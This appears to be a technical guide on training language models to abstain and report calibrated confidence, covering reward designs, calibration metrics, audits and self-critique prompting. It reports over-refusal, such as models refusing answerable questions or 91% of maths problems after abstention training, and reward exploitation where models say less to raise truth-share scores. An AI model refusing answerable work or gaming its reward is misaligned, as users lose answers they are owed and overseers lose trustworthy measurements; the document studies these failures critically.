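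*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps the three-way reward and adjusts only the advantage of abstentions, adding 1 − 2q, where q is the share of non-abstaining attempts that were right. The adjustment ranges from +1 if all of those attempts were wrong to −1 if all were right. On a score that combines how many unanswerable questions the model declined with how many of its refusals were justified, TIAR beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets. Each model was trained only once, so this result is hard to distinguish from no improvement.

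Che and colleagues propose a more thorough fix, in which the model cannot abstain during training. It must answer every question and report its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. After training, the system shows an answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, which an operator can change without retraining the model.

With this method, the 1.5B model answered about 80% of well-known questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, Che and colleagues measured confidence by applying a linear probe to the model's activations. They didn't test the confidence a model states in words, which is all most users of a commercial model can get.

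A model can also make the opposite mistake and never learn to abstain. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces in its attempts. On competition mathematics, Granite said "I don't know" in 0.03% of its answers before training and in none afterwards. Jha and colleagues then tried having the model imitate examples before reinforcement learning, with "I don't know" as the answer in a random 30% of them. The resulting model got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% and 34% for reinforcement learning alone. It gave 31 fewer right answers per 100 questions and only 8 fewer wrong ones, probably in part because the random examples taught it to refuse problems it could solve.

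### The hallucination tax

Developers use a lot of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Almost all of these problems have a solution, so a model never earns a reward for saying "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the side effects on four small open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards.

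In one example, Shi and colleagues altered a competition problem. In the original, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 upwards on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. They removed the information that the list starts at 1, which leaves many possible answers. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

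Researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to make thousands of unanswerable maths problems by deleting a condition, making it vague or adding a contradiction. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on primary-school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems, and stayed at 72% on a third test. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed until 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

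On factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, but all their answerable test questions were in mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would also score close to 100%, so they would also need to test the model on factual questions that have answers.

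The training data also had faults. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's problems and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable. Some of the rest presumably still had a solution, and rewarding the model for refusing those teaches it to give up on problems it could solve.

### Explaining what is missing

"I don't know" is a poor response to a question with a missing detail, because the user could often supply it. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B to name the missing detail. For example, if a problem defines x but asks for x² + y, a useful reply points out that y is undefined.

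The model first learned to imitate 4,600 worked examples. It then went through reinforcement learning on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earned 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what was missing added 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention −1. The model also earned 1 point for following the required format.

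| Version | Answerable: right (%) | Answerable: refused (%) | Unanswerable: refused (%) | Unanswerable: refused with correct explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No penalty for needless refusal | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Without a penalty for needless refusal, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered. With the penalty, Abstain-R1 still refused a fifth of them, and its accuracy on answerable questions was about 10 percentage points lower than that of the version trained without unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues describe performance on answerable questions as preserved, but this is true only in comparison with the untrained model.

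Prompting achieved much of the same effect without training. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained 3B model refused 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained 44.4%, but its needless refusals rose to 23.2%. With the same technique, a 32B model gave more correct explanations and fewer needless refusals than Abstain-R1. For anyone with access to a larger model, this is worth trying before training a small one.

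Recognising an unanswerable question is a different skill from recognising an unknown fact. When a question has an answer, Abstain-R1's reward gives a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1, so guessing is always better than abstaining on facts the model has never learned. Shi and colleagues' reward gives both 0, which also favours guessing because a guess may be right. A model could therefore become very good at spotting questions with an undefined variable and still make up a person's date of birth. To prevent both errors, a developer needs unanswerable questions in the training data and a reward that penalises wrong answers to answerable ones.

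### Rewards for long answers

A long answer such as a biography or a medical explanation can't be scored simply as right, wrong or an abstention. One alternative is to reward the share of its claims that an automated checker finds true. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that such checkers are too slow to score every attempt during training, and that language models are unreliable judges of long answers without outside evidence.

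A model trained to maximize the share of its claims that are true can raise its score by saying less, even if the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose a patient asks about a drug's side effects. An answer with 20 claims, 18 of them true, scores 0.9. An answer with three uncontroversial claims, such as that the drug can cause nausea, scores 1.0 but omits a drug interaction that could put the patient in hospital.

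An all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only if the checker finds no error, gives the model a stronger incentive to make fewer claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, a 20-claim answer gets the reward 36% of the time and a three-claim answer 86% of the time. If the reward is instead the number of true claims, the model can increase it by adding trivia. The reward therefore has to measure whether the answer covers what the user needs as well as whether its claims are true.

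*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines these two measures. Before training, it prepares a checklist for each question of relevant, verified facts that the original model could already state. During training, one part of the reward measures how much of the checklist the answer covers, and a separate model estimates whether the claims are true. This avoids a web search for every attempt. It also encourages the model to use what it knows instead of inventing more, but the checklist may omit important facts that the original model didn't know.

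Models that reason before answering can reach a right answer through false statements. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes adding a reward for supported reasoning to the one for a correct final answer. A language model judges whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning. This could matter to users who read the reasoning, but the reward can only be as good as the evidence and the judge.

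Prasad and colleagues counted claims before and after training, which shows whether a model has started to say less but not whether it still makes the important points. For a medical service, clinicians could list the points each test answer must contain, and the developer could compare how many the model covers before and after training.

### Testing whether the training worked

A developer should compare the trained model with the untrained model, using a prompt that allows abstention and includes a few examples, and with the same model trained only for right answers. The second comparison shows how much accuracy the model loses by being cautious. It is also useful to compare against an untrained model that answers several times and takes a majority vote. Wei and colleagues found that majority voting reduced errors and increased both accuracy and abstention.

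Tests should include some questions on subjects that the training data didn't cover. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama with retrieval answered about as many factual questions correctly after R-Tuning on CRAG as before. But its accuracy on primary-school mathematics fell from 83.0% to 2.4% because it refused 91.3% of the problems. Training with the three-way reward instead raised accuracy on those problems slightly, to 84.6%.

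The most informative test of how a model handles unanswerable questions uses pairs, where one version of a question contains everything needed to answer it and the other leaves out a detail. A model that refuses both has learned to refuse without distinguishing between them. The test also needs obscure factual questions that have answers the model is unlikely to know, since a model can recognize when a detail is missing and still guess at facts it doesn't know.

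This kind of training can damage a model's general skills, and a single test can easily miss the damage. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama with the three-way reward, its accuracy on primary-school mathematics rose from 83.7% to 85.5%, but its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. Abstentions on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 2.1% to 28.1%. KARL kept accuracy on that benchmark at 62.5%.

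The figures for abstention training all come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so a developer who trains a larger model will have to measure the drawbacks again. Repeating the training with different random seeds and recording the abstention rate throughout would also help. The average reward alone can be misleading, because it rises steadily from a negative value towards zero even when a model is collapsing and has stopped answering.

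## Getting confidence figures that match accuracy

A model can give an answer and report how likely it is to be right, instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". A company could then publish answers with at least 95% confidence automatically and send the rest to staff. For this to work, the figures must be calibrated, so that answers given at 95% are right 95% of the time. They must also show discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones.

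### Scoring a set of confidence figures

Suppose a model answers five questions at 90% confidence and gets four right, and answers another five at 60% confidence and gets two right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The answers given with 90% confidence were right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and those given with 60% confidence were right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

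The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

AUROC measures discrimination by comparing the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

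Now suppose the model gives the same ten answers but reports 60% every time.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The constant figure is perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten answers are right, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The Brier score gets slightly worse because it reflects discrimination as well as calibration. It also improves when a model gets more answers right, so the score alone can't show how reliable a model's confidence figures are.

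Calibration is easier to improve than AUROC. If tests show that answers given with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, software can display 80% instead. This doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't improve AUROC.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimate how many right answers a model must withhold when its confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers, which would leave about 36 per hundred questions instead of 75. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

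Most published AUROCs for realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches 0.95 on questions that demand a lot of knowledge. Obeso and colleagues' best probe exceeded 0.95 on trivia, but not on long answers.

### Obtaining a figure

The most direct source of a confidence figure is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where software can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In free text, a right answer with many possible wordings can get a low probability. One workaround is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the confidence figure.

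Models that reason before answering cause another problem, because the answer is usually determined by the time they write it down. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that the answer's token probabilities were far too high in such a model, with an ECE of 0.36. But the probabilities also had an AUROC of 0.72, the best of any method in that test, so they would have been quite useful if converted to realistic percentages.

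Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, but any model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This takes almost no extra computation. But the model generates the figure like any other text, so it depends on the wording of the prompt and on patterns learned in training. Some models use only a few values. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers to one set of multiple-choice questions.

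*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. Token probabilities had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.44 against 0.53. But when the researchers used each method to select the same number of answers, 57% of those chosen by stated confidence were wrong, compared with 60% for token probabilities. Neither method performed well enough here for practical use.

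A third kind of confidence figure is the share of sampled answers that agree. If eight of ten answers have the same meaning, the confidence is 80%. Like semantic entropy, this can't expose errors the model repeats every time. For a commercial model, it makes sense to start by asking it to state its confidence as a percentage, then test whether sampling improves the AUROC enough to justify the cost.

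### Calibration before and after post-training

In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. The models could also judge fairly well whether their own free-text answers were correct, and did better if they first saw several of their other attempts at the same question. The researchers then trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

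GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than after pretraining alone. The two kinds of training favour different probabilities. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by giving each answer its true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the best probability to give it is 60%. A reward for right answers alone favours giving that answer every time, which pushes its token probability towards 100%.

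Post-training damages the calibration of some kinds of confidence more than others. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions. The confidence percentages these assistants stated were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

### How well current models do

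*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question three times. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always reported 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

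Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several others. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

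ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, since its Brier score matches Claude's to three decimal places. On the unknowable questions, many models reported 25% but were right considerably more often. This counts as underconfidence, though it may also mean that some right options were easier to guess than intended.

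In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from pictures of charts and answer simple questions about them, and found that the same stated confidence can mean quite different things.

| Model | Average stated confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 84.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3 | 97.1 |

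A 95% confidence threshold for accepting answers would suit GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but it would accept too many wrong answers from Gemini and probably reject many right ones from Fable.

Sánchez also gave six models 41 questions about invented financial files, with the relevant documents hidden among irrelevant ones. Accuracy was at least 92% on questions that needed two linked look-ups and 38–71% on those that needed five. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The study has a single author, who works at the company Toryx, and an audit of its grading software found that several conclusions depended on how it marked answers. Still, the drop in accuracy from two look-ups to five is a good reason not to rely on calibration results from easy questions.

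An average can also hide calibration errors at high confidence, where they matter most. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 when they filled gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, however, the calibration error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini. A system that accepts only high-confidence answers would therefore be much safer with GPT-5.2.

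Studies disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in every set-up tested. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found the opposite on questions from a prediction market. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 0.120. Claude was the only model that did even slightly better than giving every event the same 40% chance.

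ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by changing only GPT-5's reasoning effort. A comparison between GPT and Claude can't isolate that effect, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, and was about the same (0.121) at the high setting. The effect may also depend on the kind of question. More reasoning can expose a mistake in arithmetic, but in a forecast it may only add arguments for the model's first guess.

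### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model to report better figures by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for one answer.

Take an answer that is right 60% of the time. If the model states 95%, it loses 0.05² when it is right and 0.95² when it is wrong, so the average loss is

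0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.36

If a model with a 60% chance of being right states 60% confidence, its average squared-error loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and no other figure gives a smaller loss. In general, if p is the chance of being right and q is the stated confidence, the average loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

The reward must also encourage right answers. With the squared term alone, a model would lose nothing by giving an obviously wrong answer at 0% confidence, but would lose 0.24 on average by giving an honest answer at 60% confidence. Adding c fixes this because an answer with honest confidence p then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The 60% answer therefore earns 0.36, and the deliberately wrong one earns 0.

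Some other proper scoring rules would not work here. The logarithmic score penalises the 60% answer by about 0.67 on average, even when that confidence is accurate. The answer's total reward would be 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer at 0% would be better. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with proper scoring rules that have suitably limited penalties, such as the Brier score.

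They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Unfamiliar datasets: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
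|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

When the model was trained only for right answers, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to the share of its answers that were wrong. Together with an AUROC of 0.50, this implies that it stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. Training with the combined reward reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

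On unfamiliar datasets, the combined reward roughly halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still large. Answers given with 90% confidence could easily be right only 70% of the time. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

Even on HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.69, slightly below that of the model Yona and colleagues simulated. The confidence figures were an excellent guide to how many answers in a group were right, but only a moderate guide to which ones.

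The reward improved calibration far more than prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a figure, though the analysis also helped. Without it, the model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03, but the model wrote fewer than half as many tokens. Asking the model trained only for right answers to write the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Turning confidence into a decision

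If the figures are calibrated, software can apply the threshold rule to them directly. Zong and colleagues instead tried to have the model make the decision itself. Their method, I-CALM, uses a single prompt that contains a request for a confidence figure, the points for each outcome, and five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

In the main test, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p). This is greater than 0.4 when p is above 0.7, so the model should answer if it is more than 70% sure. When it abstained, a second prompt asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

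The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The table shows the number of right and wrong answers per hundred questions. Zong and colleagues set the confidence cut-off so that it and I-CALM produced the same number of answers.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 / 52 | 56 / 44 | 31 / 66 |
| "Say I don't know if uncertain" | 23 / 6 | 48 / 23 | 0 / 0 |
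| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38 / 18 | 47 / 23 | 19 / 26 |
| I-CALM | 36 / 20 | 48 / 23 | 22 / 23 |

For every hundred questions, I-CALM withheld 32 of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers and 9 of its right ones. But a simple cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better for that model and almost as well for Gemini. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the best comparable method, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Most of that average comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest model. The score rose 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini, and fell 8% for GPT-5 mini.

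When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence figure, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions, compared with 56% when it did. Announcing the points worked less reliably. If GPT-5 mini had followed them with accurate confidence, at most 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 35.5% were. In a separate test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%.

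The model evidently took the points as a general hint to be cautious and did not calculate with them. An operator who needs a particular error rate should therefore ask the model for its confidence figure, use test questions to choose a cut-off, and have ordinary software apply it.

### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A single confidence figure is less useful for a long answer, where some claims may be certain and others doubtful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful claims and guarantee how often the remaining text will be free of errors.

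Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer a set of calibration questions and split each answer into claims. GPT-4 then wrote five more answers to each question, and each claim's score was the number of these that also contained it. People marked the claims true or false, so for each answer Mohri and Hashimoto could work out the lowest cut-off score that would remove every false claim. If an answer's most frequently repeated false claim appeared in three of the five extra answers, the cut-off for that answer had to be above three.

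Suppose there are nine calibration answers and the operator wants 80% of new answers to contain no false claims. The procedure ranks the nine answers' lowest safe cut-offs and uses the eighth lowest. A new answer's lowest safe cut-off is unknown, but if the answer comes from the same source as the other nine, that cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions in the ranking. The chosen cut-off is high enough in eight of those ten.

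This argument holds even if GPT-4's scores are inaccurate. The procedure just has to delete more true claims to reach the target. On biographies, the procedure raised the share of error-free answers from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points by deleting a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by deleting about 10%.

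The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which here means that the calibration questions and the new ones come from the same mix and that the system treats them identically. If users start asking about different subjects, or the provider updates the model, the guarantee no longer holds. It also applies only to the average across all questions. If two-thirds of the questions concern famous people, a system could reach 80% overall with 95% error-free answers for them and 50% for everyone else.

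Small calibration sets add uncertainty. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers per dataset and used half of them to set the cut-off. The share of error-free answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, depending on which half they used.

An error-free answer can still leave out something important. GPT-4's original answer about "John Estes" listed four people with that name and asked for more information. The filtered version described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. GPT-4 may have invented the other three, but filtering also removed the warning that the name was ambiguous.

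### How readers judge confidence

Most chatbots don't show a confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Most of the participants had no expert knowledge of the topics.

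The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75–0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59–0.60, not much better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated how reliable the answers were.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Adding an explanation to every answer may therefore increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

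Wording had a large effect. People gave the lowest estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure", higher ones when it began "I am somewhat sure", and the highest when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

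However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. A low-confidence answer should therefore come with a way to check it, such as a link to a source or a staff member to ask.

Yona and colleagues recommend wording that reflects whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. Adding "I may be wrong" to every reply, like always reporting 60% confidence, doesn't help readers tell which answers are more reliable. Even when the wording matches the model's consistency, the model will confidently state errors that it makes consistently.

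### Auditing a system's confidence figures

An audit should use questions like the ones the system will receive, with the same prompt, documents and search tools. Someone should check the answer key first, because a wrong key makes a model look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, which raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33% to 43% and reduced its calibration error from 45 to 36 percentage points.

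The number of answers in each bin determines how precise the results are. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a bin in which 80% of the answers are right.

| Answers in the bin | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

About 100 answers per bin are enough to find large errors, so five bins need about 500 questions. Small samples also inflate the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that spread 200 answers evenly across ten bins would still have an ECE of about 0.07 on average, by chance. Asking the same 200 questions three times shows how stable the figures are, but it doesn't replace 400 new questions.

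Bins that are too wide can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it states 90%, and 90% of the time when it states 60%. If it uses the two figures equally often, a single bin from 50% to 100% has an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 75%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each figure, the ECE is 0.3. Many models state high confidence most of the time, so bins with equal numbers of answers are usually better than bins of equal width. The report should also include the Brier score, which doesn't depend on bins, and the AUROC.

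Results need to be separated by subject, because overconfidence in one subject can cancel out underconfidence in another when they are combined. An insurer might separate questions about policy wording, claims procedures and medical cover, and also separate simple look-ups from questions that require information from several documents. Refusals need to be counted separately, because leaving them out makes a model that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is.

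The auditor should choose the cut-off on one half of the questions and test it on the other half. The most important results are the error rate among answers above the cut-off and the share of right answers that the system withholds. If the operator wants at most 5% errors, three errors in 100 accepted answers are weak evidence that the system meets that target, because the true rate could be above 8%. With 30 errors in 1,000, the upper limit on the true rate is about 4%.

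The operator should keep the test questions private and repeat the audit whenever the model, prompt or document collection changes. A newer model may answer more questions correctly and still need a different cut-off. Until the new audit is finished, staff should review the answers that the old cut-off would have released automatically.

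## Prompting a model to argue against its own answer

A consider-the-opposite prompt instructs a model to give reasons why its first answer may be wrong before settling on a final one. It needs no training or search tool, so any user can try it. The idea comes from research on overconfidence in people, and it is less clear that it works on language models.

### Contrary reasons in people

People are overconfident on hard questions too. The textbook extract *From The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people market reports on 12 stocks and asked whether each stock would rise or fall. The participants were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, but their average confidence was 65%. Overconfidence was greatest when accuracy was near chance and shrank as accuracy rose. Above 80% accuracy, people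 were often underconfident.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suggested that people look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. In their first experiment, participants answered two-choice questions. Listing reasons for and against each answer before choosing brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. In the second experiment, participants chose first and then wrote down reasons. Their confidence judgements improved when they wrote a reason against the chosen answer, but not when they wrote only a supporting reason. *Known Unknowns* (2015) describes abundant later evidence that people concentrate on the hypothesis they favour and neglect the alternatives.

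The exercise made people's confidence better calibrated, which is different from making their answers more accurate. Someone who lowers an estimate from 90% to 70% after thinking of an objection is better calibrated but gives the same answer. The exercise also doesn't always work. When researchers asked some lawyers to list reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case, the lawyers' predictions were no better calibrated.

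Another reason to doubt that the method transfers to models is that a model told to write an objection will nearly always produce a fluent one, whether or not the answer is right. A person who struggles to think of an objection, by contrast, can take that difficulty as a sign that the answer is sound.

### Counting the answers lost

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. An engineer then prompts it to argue against each answer and reconsider. Of the 300 wrong answers, 40 become right, and of the 700 right answers, 60 become wrong, so the model now gets 680 right. A report that listed only the 40 corrections would make the prompt look like a success.

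The prompt loses answers even though it is better at fixing errors than at causing them. It fixed 13.3% of the wrong answers and spoiled 8.6% of the right ones, but there were more right answers to spoil. If a is the original accuracy, f the share of wrong answers fixed and d the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = f(1 − a) − da

The prompt helps only if f/d is greater than a/(1 − a). For a model that is right 70% of the time, the prompt must be at least 2.3 times as likely to fix an error as to spoil a right answer. At 90% accuracy the ratio has to be 9, so a prompt that helped a weak model can harm a more accurate successor. With the same f and d as above, a model that started with 400 right answers would gain about 46.

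Even with 1,000 questions, the result could be due to chance. If each of the 100 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a net gain or loss of at least 20 would occur about 6% of the time.

Keeping the original answers but abstaining wherever the model changed its answer would lower the score in this example. It would withhold 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which is a net loss even when a wrong answer loses a full point. A changed answer is a useful warning only if most of the answers that change were originally wrong.

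### When reasoning reinforces a preference

Language models tend to prefer some answer letters in multiple-choice tests, regardless of the question. In *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) tested whether reasoning would remove this preference. They measured it in Llama 3.1 8B with a dummy question whose four options were identical, then tested the model on MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions on 57 subjects.

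The study compared three methods. The first, counterfactual prompting, asks the model about each of the four options separately ("do you believe choice A is most correct?") and selects the option with the highest probability of "Yes". The second has the model reason before answering those four questions, starting with "Let's think step by step". The third, Agnostically Primed Chain of Thought (APriCoT), has the model reason about each option separately, starting with, for example, "Let's evaluate choice A step by step". The reasoning about each option is used only to judge that option.

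| Method | Accuracy (%) | Variation in choices explained by letter preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompting | 37.96 | 68 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 35.56 | 93 |
| APriCoT | 42.79 | 35 |

Ordinary reasoning made the bias worse. The model chose C for nearly every question and never chose D, although the right answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters. Moore and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, with the model settling on an option early and then reasoning in support of it. The correlation with the dummy question was negative, meaning the model tended to avoid the letters it had preferred there, and they have no explanation for this.

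APriCoT reduced the bias because the model had to reason about options it would otherwise have skipped. Koriat and colleagues similarly had their participants examine both answers before choosing. But APriCoT generated 40 passages of reasoning per question, compared with 10 for ordinary reasoning, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain. The model was also small and limited to 100 tokens of reasoning at a time, and its best score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The method needs a list of possible answers, which most real questions don't have.

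### Counterarguments in forecasting

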